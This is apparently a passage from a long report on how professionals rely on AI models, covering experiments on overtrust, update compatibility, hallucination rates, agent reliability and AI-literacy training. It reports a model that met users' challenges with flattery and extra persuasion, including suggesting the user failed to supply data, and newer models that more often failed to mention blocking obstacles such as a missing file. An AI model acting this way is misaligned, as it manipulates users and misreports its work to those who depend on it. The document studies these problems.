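*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment with 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on inventing and marketing a new shoe, and GPT-4 helped them work faster and better. The others had to advise a fictitious company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the meaning of the figures. The researchers had designed the problem so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion when given the same material and instructions.

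Among the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to using it. The consultants were highly selected and worked in their own field, on the type of problem their employer uses to interview applicants, and most of them could have solved it alone.

The AI users also finished sooner, in about 31 minutes on average, or 26 with the introduction, compared with 38 for those without AI. Graders found their recommendations more coherent, with an average score of 6.9, or 7.3 with the introduction, compared with 5.9. A manager who judged the work by its coherence would have preferred the two groups that were wrong more often, so an error that the consultant overlooks can become harder for the next reader to notice.

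Some of the consultants did question GPT-4's advice. A later paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, examined how it responded. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers analysed the conversations of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output on what appears to be the same brand problem. GPT-4 seldom revised its recommendation. It first added more statistics and analysis to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. With further questioning, it used a wider range of tactics, such as showing its calculations or suggesting that the user had failed to supply the data.

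The conversations probably come from the 2023 experiment. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, the same number that used GPT-4 on the brand problem. If the 72 are the consultants in that group who tried to validate its output, about 70% never tried. That would be at least as worrying as the persuasion, because consultants who never doubt an answer don't need to be persuaded to accept it.

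Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, finds the study unconvincing. He objects that GPT-4 from 2023 is a dated model to study and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. He adds that a model asked to validate its answer will defend it, as people do. This last point is fair, because a consultant who writes "are you sure? justify this" has asked for an argument for the recommendation.

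Other research has found the opposite, with models abandoning an answer when a user rebuts it. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models did so about 56% of the time on average when the user gave a full written rebuttal, and casual objections without any reasoning could be even more effective. The researchers also found signs that the length of the challenge mattered more than the quality of its reasoning, much as the length of an explanation swayed readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

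The two findings have much the same consequence for a user, although they seem to conflict. If a model changes its answer after 56% of challenges, whether it was right or wrong, then its response to a challenge tells the user nothing about whether the answer was correct. Challenging a model is useful only to the extent that it changes wrong answers more often than right ones, and the user can't tell from the conversation whether it does. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat, which avoids the problem but takes time.

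A narrower question can still help. If a lawyer asks which page of the transcript contains a statement, she can check that page herself, however persuasive the answer is.

### Where expertise helps

Experts who can produce the right answer themselves may still fail to notice that an answer they are reading is wrong. The consultants and the doctors were all experts, but their expertise helped them to different degrees. The doctors had to give their own answer before they saw CORA's. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, the disagreement gave them a reason to hesitate, and they kept their answer about two times in three. The consultants could start with GPT-4's analysis. Their skill lay in reading the interviews closely and seeing how they affected the interpretation of the figures, and with a finished analysis in front of them they could easily skip that step. Their shorter working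 times suggest that some did.

This would suggest that professionals should form a view before consulting a model, at least on points that matter. The evidence is only indirect, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. In the 2026 trial that Bokov and colleagues describe, doctors' overall accuracy improved whether they formed their own opinion before or after seeing the AI's, but this doesn't show how many of the AI's errors they caught.

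Seniority seems to matter less than expected. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 made no clear difference to either residents or fully qualified doctors, but about a dozen of each used it, so the trial could have detected only a large difference. In the CORA experiment, doctors at every level of experience improved.

Professionals are best at noticing errors that contradict general knowledge of their field. A dermatologist knows which drugs suit which conditions, and an accountant knows that a balance sheet has to balance. This knowledge is little help with specific details. A tax lawyer is no better than anyone else at guessing whether a footnote gives the right page number, and the better she knows the law, the more authentic an invented quotation may seem to her if it states the law correctly. People who know about AI can miss these errors too. Axios reports that a journalist who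 covered AI lost his job in 2026 after he published quotations that an AI had made up in a story about a misbehaving AI agent.

Omissions are even harder to notice than false statements, because nothing on the page is wrong. Axios also describes a study at Yale in which first-year medical students revised their patient notes using AI-generated drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long the patient had had the symptoms. A student who had just spoken to the patient might remember that he had been coughing for six weeks and add that back. A specialist who reads the notes a month later knows far more medicine, but she can't tell from a fluent and accurate paragraph that the patient ever said how long he had been coughing.

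## What happens when the model changes

Professionals who use a model for long enough may learn where it tends to fail, even if they miss some of its errors. But what they learn applies to one version, and developers keep releasing new ones. An update can change what the model gets wrong while the product's name and appearance stay the same.

### When a better model gives worse results

A more accurate version of a model can leave a user trusting it too much on some questions and too little on others. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of a lawyer's 100 routine questions. After long use she knows exactly which 80, and she does the other 20 herself. The developer then releases a version that gets 90 right. It answers 18 of the 20 questions that the old version got wrong, but it fails on 8 of the 80 that the old version got right. If she keeps relying on the model for the same 80 questions,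 she accepts 8 wrong answers and does 18 questions by hand that the model would get right.

Bansal and colleagues call the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right the compatibility of the update. Let A(x, h(x)) be 1 if model h is right on case x and 0 if it is wrong. With h₁ as the old model and h₂ as the new one, compatibility is

C(h₁, h₂) = Σₓ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σₓ A(x, h₁(x)).

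In the lawyer's case this is 72/80, or 90%.

In Bansal and colleagues' game, accepting a right answer earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16. With those payoffs, she earned 80 × 4 = 320 cents before the update and earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents after it. A colleague who accepts all 100 answers without thinking would have gone from nothing to 200 cents. The update therefore helps the careless user and halves the careful one's earnings, at least until she learns the new boundary, when she could earn 360 cents.

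Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of an update on paid online workers, who judged whether objects were defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. Halfway through the 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update removed errors without adding any. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. The first group's scores improved. The second group did worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their scores eventually recovered, but they saw the result of every decision, which professionals often don't.

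A developer who announces only that accuracy has risen from 80% to 90% hasn't told users how compatible the update is. The new model's 10 errors could all fall on questions that the old one got right, for a compatibility of 87.5%, or none of them could, for 100%. The general rule is that compatibility can't be lower than

1 − (new error rate / old accuracy).

Two very accurate versions of a model can't be badly incompatible overall. In Bansal and colleagues' example of a hospital readmission system, accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, so the new version must be right in at least 97.9% of the cases the old one got right. But the new version errs on elderly patients, the group on whom the doctor had learned to trust the system. If all the errors fall on them and they make up a fifth of her patients, the system is wrong for one in ten of the people she no longer double-checks.

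Weaker systems can change more when they are updated. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The versions trained on more data were better by the usual measure, but compatibility was only between 40% and 76%. Penalising new errors during training raised it, at first with little loss of performance. These were not language models, and few updates involve 25 times as much data, so the figures show only that low compatibility is possible.

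### Whether users notice a change

A user who knew that the model had changed could at least be more careful for a while. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice a change when nobody tells them. Its 252 participants used face recognition software, not a language model, to search a collection of American Civil War portraits for other photographs of a given person. Each participant did eight searches, and for each search the software chose at random between two Microsoft models, from 2017 and 2021. From the second search onwards, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

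The older of the two models returned 378 candidates on average and the newer one 20, and the newer one ranked correct matches much higher. Participants comparing two searches could see the number of results for each, but they were right about whether the model had changed in only 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. They thought the model had changed in 57% of the cases where it had, and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't. Participants leaned towards "changed" in both cases, so these figures don't support Mohanty and colleagues' description of them as better at identifying changes than at noticing when the model stayed the same.

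People relied mainly on how accurate the model seemed. Neither the number of results nor the waiting time, which the researchers sometimes lengthened to 12 seconds, measurably affected their judgments. Their sense of accuracy had some value, since they gave the newer model an average of 34 on a scale from −100 to 100 and the older one 18, without knowing which was which. But one search is poor evidence, because most searches used a different photograph, and a difficult photograph can make a good model look bad. A lawyer who gets a weak answer likewise can't easily tell whether the model has changed or her question was harder than usual.

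Participants found 63% of the correct matches in the results with the newer model, compared with 56% with the older one, but they were no better at avoiding false matches. They also spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the newer model, perhaps because they had fewer candidates to look through. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to how they worked, except that they scrolled through about two more results.

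In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs knew about the update and could switch between the two models. Over two weeks and 100 photographs, they preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. Their theories about the difference conflicted. Two thought the old model focused on hats, while another thought it used a wide range of facial features. One suspected that the new model could read writing on the photographs. Some found the old model slower, although both took the same time. So users may not be able to work out what has changed, even when they know a model is new and can compare it with the old one.

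It is hard to know how far this applies to language models. A chatbot's tone is easier to notice than a ranking of faces, and Mohanty and colleagues mention the backlash from users of Replika, a companion chatbot, after updates changed how it talked. Users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, have also discussed apparent changes in its suggestions. But people who notice nothing don't complain, so complaints can't show what share of users noticed. Users who notice a new tone also learn little from it about whether the answers are more accurate. However, the participants in the experiment had only eight searches, while a professional who has used one model daily for months would have a firmer impression to compare with the new version.

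### How much current models differ

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a wide range of subjects. When a model doesn't give the right answer, it has either guessed wrong or declined to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of these cases in which the model guessed. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

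These rates are easy to misread, because they aren't the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on 4% of the other 40, so it gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 38 times. The other guesses on 59% of them and gives about 24 wrong answers. When the first model gives an answer, it is right

60 / (60 + 1.6) ≈ 97%

of the time, and the second is right

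60 / (60 + 23.6) ≈ 72%

of the time. Both models know the same facts, but a user who has learned from the first that an answer is nearly always right would be badly misled by the second. Someone who switched in the other direction would waste a lot of time on checking.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In September, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined to answer nearly every question would have a low rate but be of little use.

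Successive models from one developer can differ too. When Google introduced Argon at the end of September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributed the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Carbon followed four weeks later. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it was better at coding and knowledge work but had a higher hallucination rate. Google at first gave only selected users access to either model, so few professionals will have experienced this change.

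OpenAI's models moved the other way. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November was 59%, but this isn't directly comparable with the September figures because Artificial Analysis removed questions in October that had become too easy for the best models. A professional who followed these numbers would have to keep up with changes in the test as well as in the models.

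An update can also improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

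An accountant might ask a model to reconcile four bank accounts when one of the statements is missing. If the old version always told her about missing files, she has reason to think it had all four statements when it didn't report any missing. That inference is less safe with the new version, and she can't tell this from the output. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions, so the risk also depends on which product she uses. Artificial Analysis found a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on one coding test because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

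Old failings can return as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble inferring what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was in the past. This is one commentator's judgement, although he reports that most of the feedback on the model was negative. If he is right, people who had stopped spelling out their instructions would need to spell them out again.

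### Accuracy has improved faster than consistency

Frequent updates would matter less if each generation of models were more predictable than the last. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models were used as agents on 165 general tasks, which involved browsing the web and working with files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions.

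To measure how consistent the results were, the researchers took the share p of attempts that succeeded on a task and calculated

(2p − 1)²,

then averaged this over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 on a task, and so does one that always fails. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give only 0.04. It may seem strange to reward constant failure, but a user can learn to avoid a task that an agent always gets wrong.

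Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, a measure that combines consistency with robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones. Consistency remained low even in the newest models, and agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem, so they vary more from one attempt to the next. Many agents were also sensitive to rewording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" could lead to different results.

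Recent models did break fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, such as the requirement to charge the correct amount. The confidence they reported also matched their actual success rates more closely. But on the general tasks, their confidence was not noticeably better than older models' at separating successes from failures, a problem they share with the lawyer who is 70% sure of every answer.

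Inconsistency makes an agent hard to learn about. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, a user who tries it three times before relying on it has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no failure.

The problem may be smaller for short questions. On the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always repeated its earlier result, right or wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested older models on longer tasks, where a different early step can change everything that follows. Their customer-service test also had only 26 tasks. Their results are more relevant to a lawyer who delegates a research project than to one who asks a single question.

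### How long it takes to learn a new model

The lawyer with 5,000 contracts would have had to check nearly 300 summaries, and find no errors, to show that the tool's error rate was below 1%. The general rule is that n answers without an error rule out, at the usual 95% level, error rates above about 3/n, as long as the errors are independent. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

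OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, roughly 50 working days later. A user who fully checked one answer each working day in between and found no errors could have shown only that the error rate was below about 6%. To show that it was below 1%, she would have had to check six answers a day, all on the same kind of task, and find no errors. She would have had to do this separately for contracts, tax questions and summaries of testimony.

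The figure of 300 also assumes that she finds no errors. If she finds one, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and she needs around 470 answers to show an error rate below 1%. She will often find at least one error even with a good model. If the true rate is 0.5%, half her target, the chance of at least one error in 300 answers is 78%.

She would be no quicker to notice that an update had made the model worse. Suppose the error rate on her questions doubles from 1% to 2%. She should then expect two errors in the next 100 answers instead of one, but there is a 40% chance that she will see one or none. That chance is higher if she overlooks some errors, as the doctors and consultants in the experiments did.

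These calculations treat every new model as a complete stranger, which is too pessimistic. If the old version's error rate on a task was e₁, the new version's rate e₂ can be no higher than

e₁ + (1 − C)(1 − e₁),

where C is the compatibility of the update on that task. This is simply the old errors, in case the new version repeats them all, plus any new ones. With an old error rate of 1% and a compatibility of 99%, the new rate is at most 2%, so most of what she learned is still useful. With a compatibility of 90%, it could be nearly 11%. Developers who published compatibility for common professional tasks could therefore save their users a great deal of checking.

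A user may be able to stay on an old version for a while, and an organisation can combine the checks of many employees. But a lawyer who practises alone and relies on her own experience probably won't have enough time between two releases to establish that a model is very reliable.

### Adopting too late and then too much

Few people count errors like this. They are more likely to form a general opinion of AI and revise it now and then. In an appendix to their paper on human projection, Dreyfuss and Raux work out what happens to such an opinion as the technology improves.

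In one thought experiment, a firm has some tasks that people find easy and some that people find hard, and it can give each kind to people or to an AI. The AI can do nothing at first and everything in the end. In between, it will usually overtake people on one kind of task before the other. The best policy is therefore to begin without AI, then use it for some tasks, and finally use it for everything.

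A firm that projects completely can't follow this path. It believes that the AI has a single level of ability and that the same tasks are hard for it as for people. The firm picks the level that best fits the results it has seen and concludes either that the AI is better than people at everything or that it is worse at everything, so it uses AI for all its tasks or for none.

Suppose people solve 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, as they did in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. The AI does equally well on both kinds and slowly improves, and the firm judges it by its average success. People average 50.5%, so the firm switches to the AI when it passes that level. The table gives the number of right answers out of 200, with 100 problems of each kind.

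| AI's success rate | What the projecting firm does | Right answers | Right answers with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Uses no AI | 101 | 108 |
| 45% | Uses no AI | 101 | 123 |
| 55% | Uses AI for everything | 110 | 133 |
| 66% | Uses AI for everything | 132 | 144 |
| 80% | Uses AI for everything | 160 | 160 |

The firm should start giving the AI hard problems as soon as it passes 23%, but it waits until about 50%. It then also hands over the easy problems, which people do better until the AI reaches 78%. The firm's loss is greatest around the time it switches. Dreyfuss and Raux prove more generally that projection delays adoption and then typically leads to too much of it.

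They also show that using no AI is always a stable outcome. A firm that never uses AI sees none of its results, so its experience never contradicts its low opinion. Likewise, a lawyer who gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 after it invented a case may still think of it as it was then. Her work will have taken longer than it needed to, but she will have no failures of her own to regret.

This is a mathematical model, not a record of how firms behave. It assumes complete projection, whereas people in the experiments treated ChatGPT only partly like a person. It also leaves out colleagues, competitors and the news, any of which might lead a sceptic to try again. The best language models are now so accurate in written mathematics that the middle stage, in which they beat people only at the hard problems, may be largely over there. That stage is probably more relevant to long tasks and to work that mixes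 text with images, where models' abilities are still uneven.

### What survives an update

Some of what a user knows about a model isn't specific to one version, so she doesn't have to start from nothing with every release.

The argument about birthdays, for example, follows from how developers train language models, so it should apply to the next model as long as they keep training them in a similar way. A lawyer who has learned to be careful with the names of minor cases and local witnesses can keep that habit. But the next model may respond differently when it lacks such a fact. The guessing rates of 4% and 59% show that "it makes something up" and "it tells me when it doesn't know" are beliefs about particular models.

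She can also keep distinguishing between a product that copies a judge's words from a database and one that composes new text. A better model will misquote less often, but any quotation it composes still needs checking against the source. A confident tone is still weak evidence of accuracy. For long tasks, Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that for at least two years one success has been a poor guarantee of the next.

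A professional's knowledge of her own work stays useful longest as models change. She knows which mistakes would hurt a client and where to check the facts. Searching the transcript would have exposed the invented witnesses in Aarons's brief, whichever model had written it.

Other knowledge goes out of date much sooner, including error rates, lists of tasks that a model does well, and habits such as assuming that no file was missing because the model didn't mention one. Advice not to rely on AI for simple arithmetic was sound in the days of ChatGPT 3.5 but is mostly wrong for today's best models.

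Knowledge that still applies after a model changes can help a user see where to be careful, but not how careful to be. In the example of two models with the same factual knowledge, about one in 40 of the first model's answers is wrong, compared with more than one in four of the second's. Nobody could work out that difference from the general principle that rare facts are risky. Under Opinion 512, lawyers are expected to understand the specific tool they use, and an update can make much of that understanding obsolete.

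## Whether training and warnings help

Rules on competence assume that professionals can learn what they need to know about language models, usually from a course, a guide or a better-informed colleague. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports one of the harder tests of this assumption, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the study had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

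Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

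Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the whole 14.4-point gap came from the three cases with planted errors, accuracy on those cases fell by about 29 points, to roughly 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the fall was probably steeper among those who did.

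Twenty hours is far more training than most professionals will get, and it did not fully protect these physicians. But everyone in the trial was trained, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points to these errors, or they might have lost 30, in which case the training prevented more than half of the loss. An earlier trial with 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also studied only trained physicians.

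The 14 points may also overstate how often ChatGPT misled anyone. The comparison group had correct advice, which presumably improved some of its answers. Suppose physicians get 75% of the cases right alone and 90% with correct advice. A physician who spotted every planted error would still average 75% instead of 90% on the three cases with errors, and so score 7.5 points lower over all six. The trial would have needed a third group that worked without ChatGPT to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

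In the experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who had an introduction to using GPT-4 did worse on a problem it got wrong than those who had GPT-4 without one. The introduction may have made them more willing to rely on it.

### Explaining how the system works

Many courses begin by explaining how AI works, as the Bundesnetzagentur suggests. Rismani and colleagues expected this knowledge to help people catch errors. Their 48 participants, who knew little about AI writing assistants, had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer-service job. When a participant pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had planted a mistake in two of every five suggestions, such as a verb that didn't agree with its subject.

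All participants first watched a video. Half watched a four-minute version that explained how to use the assistant, which gave them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also gave them structural knowledge, explaining that a language model generates the suggestions, that the system filters them, and that the text already on the page affects what comes next.

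The people who saw the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant works. But the writing checker Grammarly found more mistakes per word in their letters, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also accepted more of the faulty suggestions per word. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation led to overtrust by making the assistant seem more competent. One participant who had seen the longer video felt able to "use the suggestions effectively or dismiss them if they are bad". Everybody in both groups noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, but some participants still left the assistant's mistakes in, so ignorance of the errors can't be the reason.

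The result deserves only modest weight. In a pilot with eight people, the researchers had found the opposite: mistakes appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people with functional knowledge and 11% of those accepted by people with structural knowledge. Eight people are too few to establish anything, but a reversal is unsurprising if the true effect is small or absent. The analysis of accepted suggestions was also exploratory. When the researchers measured the share of accepted suggestions that contained a mistake, instead of the number per word, the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.084).

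The groups also differed in native language, which could matter for grammar. English was the native language of 16 of the 24 people who saw the short video, but only 10 of the 24 who saw the long one. Grammarly counts a writer's own mistakes along with the planted ones, so the long-video group's letters might have needed more corrections regardless of the video. The researchers found no sign that native language explained how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but this is weaker evidence that it didn't affect the finished letters.

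The experiment doesn't show that structural knowledge harms professionals, because most who use language models at work are no longer novices, and a lawyer has more reason to worry about an invented precedent than a volunteer has to worry about a misspelt word. But it is a reason not to assume that such knowledge makes people more vigilant. The video covered how the assistant produces text, not where it tends to go wrong. The argument about birthdays uses the first to explain which facts a model is likely to invent, so a lesson built around it might work better.

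### A short text and a two-hour workshop

Two experiments in schools that tried to teach the limitations of language models directly had different results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The others read only a short general introduction.

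The students then saw eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, the students could adopt ChatGPT's answer or solve it themselves.

| | Read the introduction only | Read the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Adopted right answers | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Sound decisions out of 8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

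A sound decision here means adopting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so the last row follows from the other two. The small fall in wrong answers adopted could easily be due to chance, but the larger fall in right answers adopted probably wasn't (p = 0.025). The text therefore seems to have made participants too reluctant to adopt right answers, without fixing their overtrust in wrong ones.

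The text may simply have made students more suspicious of everything ChatGPT told them. Puppart and Aru doubt this, since a general aversion should have reduced students' use of wrong answers too, but a sample of 36 is too small to reliably distinguish a fall of 7 points from a fall of 18. They also cite two earlier studies in which a short text did reduce overreliance on AI, though neither used a language model.

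In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, then gave the pupils a goal and a draft question to practise with. They predicted whether the question would get a satisfactory answer from the model, tried it, judged the answer and revised the question if necessary. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems on different subjects.

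Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Three of the six suggestions left out information that the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this. The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor suggestions, compared with 66.7% among the 40 who hadn't. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final answers averaged 11.4 points out of 20, compared with 10.3.

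The practice could explain why the workshop did better than the text, but the studies differed in many other ways. The workshop lasted about 30 times as long as the reading. Its pupils could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, while the Estonian students saw only a screenshot. The tasks also required different abilities. A French pupil could improve a vague answer by adding a missing detail to the question, whereas an Estonian student had to find a flaw in a plausible piece of mathematics. The Estonian task is closer to what a lawyer faces with a well-written brief. Clerc and colleagues did not test whether the French pupils checked facts against outside sources.

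The French result is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended it but missed the test. The workshop pupils accepted fewer of the good suggestions as well (74% against 79%), and the study couldn't establish that they had become better at telling good suggestions from poor ones. They asked more follow-up questions, which is the clearest sign that they had learned something useful.

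### Confidence among people who know about AI

Training can also make people more confident, which is a problem if their confidence grows faster than their skill. The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but their decisions were no better.

Fernandes and colleagues studied confidence in two experiments, in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reports that people with a language model in the first experiment scored about 3 points above a reference level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People who do worst on a task without AI usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. This pattern weakened or vanished with AI, and people at every level of ability tended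 to overestimate themselves.

People who knew more about AI overestimated themselves more than novices did, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that learning about AI made anyone overconfident. Confident people may be more inclined to experiment with AI and learn about it. AI literacy questionnaires also often ask people to rate their own knowledge, and people who overrate their knowledge may overrate their test performance too.

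Puppart and Aru also cite evidence on the other side, a study in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as clinicians who were "extremely familiar" with it. But this is also a correlation, and following a recommendation is a mistake only when the recommendation is wrong.

Overconfidence in one's own work differs from overtrust in a model. A lawyer might be suspicious of ChatGPT in general but think the brief she has just finished with its help is excellent, and so see no need to check it again. Overconfidence can also make people trust AI too little. Koch describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

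Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI, and about how they monitor their own thinking, predicted neither how they used the chatbot nor how well they did. A firm that supports its employees' AI literacy, as the amended EU rule requires, would therefore learn little about whether its training worked by asking employees afterwards if they felt more competent. It would learn more by giving them a summary with known errors and counting how many they found.

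### From disclaimers to traffic lights

Warnings are much cheaper than courses, and they appear while someone is using the model. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), an early comparison using GPT-4o, tested three ways of making people more careful. The first added a reminder to verify the information. The second highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third gave the reasoning but left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out.

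The 400 participants answered two logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice. On the logic questions, half of the advice was wrong. The researchers judged each warning by the ratio

share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed.

Someone who follows good and bad advice equally often has a ratio of 1. By roughly the same measure, the doctors who used CORA had a ratio of 64.3 / 35.4, or about 1.8. A warning that only makes people follow less advice, both good and bad, can leave the ratio unchanged.

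The reminder raised the ratio for the logic questions but not for the jars. The other two methods made people less likely to follow bad advice on the logic questions, but people also seem to have followed less of the good advice. None of the three clearly improved people's final answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46%. It would have reached 62% if participants had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

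This is weak evidence that disclaimers work, since the one good result came from two logic questions. Bo and colleagues also expected the effect to fade as people saw the same notice repeatedly. Commercial chatbots already carried such notices at the time, so many of the lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings had presumably seen one.

Paying people to be accurate doesn't solve the problem either, although they might ignore warnings because they have no reason to make an effort. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment using questions that the model usually got wrong. People who could consult the model answered 9% of the questions correctly, or 16% when the researchers paid them for right answers. People without the model answered 27% correctly.

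More specific warnings look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up the trial in Pakistan with another, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw two kinds of warning. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a green, amber or red light, and based on the average verdict of three language models from different families.

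The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups had the same flawed advice, so the comparison isolates the effect of the warnings better than the earlier trial isolated the effect of the errors. It can't show which warning helped. A physician could use the general figure only to judge how suspicious to be on average, but she could also use the traffic light to judge which answers to suspect, so the traffic light seems the more likely cause.

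The lights may work less well on errors a model makes on its own. The researchers chose the planted errors, and three other models would have had no special reason to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes an error because a disease is rare and poorly documented, the other models may make the same one, and the answer may get a green light. A physician who had come to depend on the lights could then be worse off than one who had never seen them.

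### Learning from repeated decisions

People can also learn a model's error boundary by making decisions and seeing the results. Han and colleagues built an exercise like this using French speech machine-translated into English. Participants were given a question about a passage and went through it one sentence at a time. They could listen to the French and read the translation, then either accept the translation or send the sentence to a professional translator. A program answered the question using the resulting text, so participants couldn't succeed by already knowing the answer.

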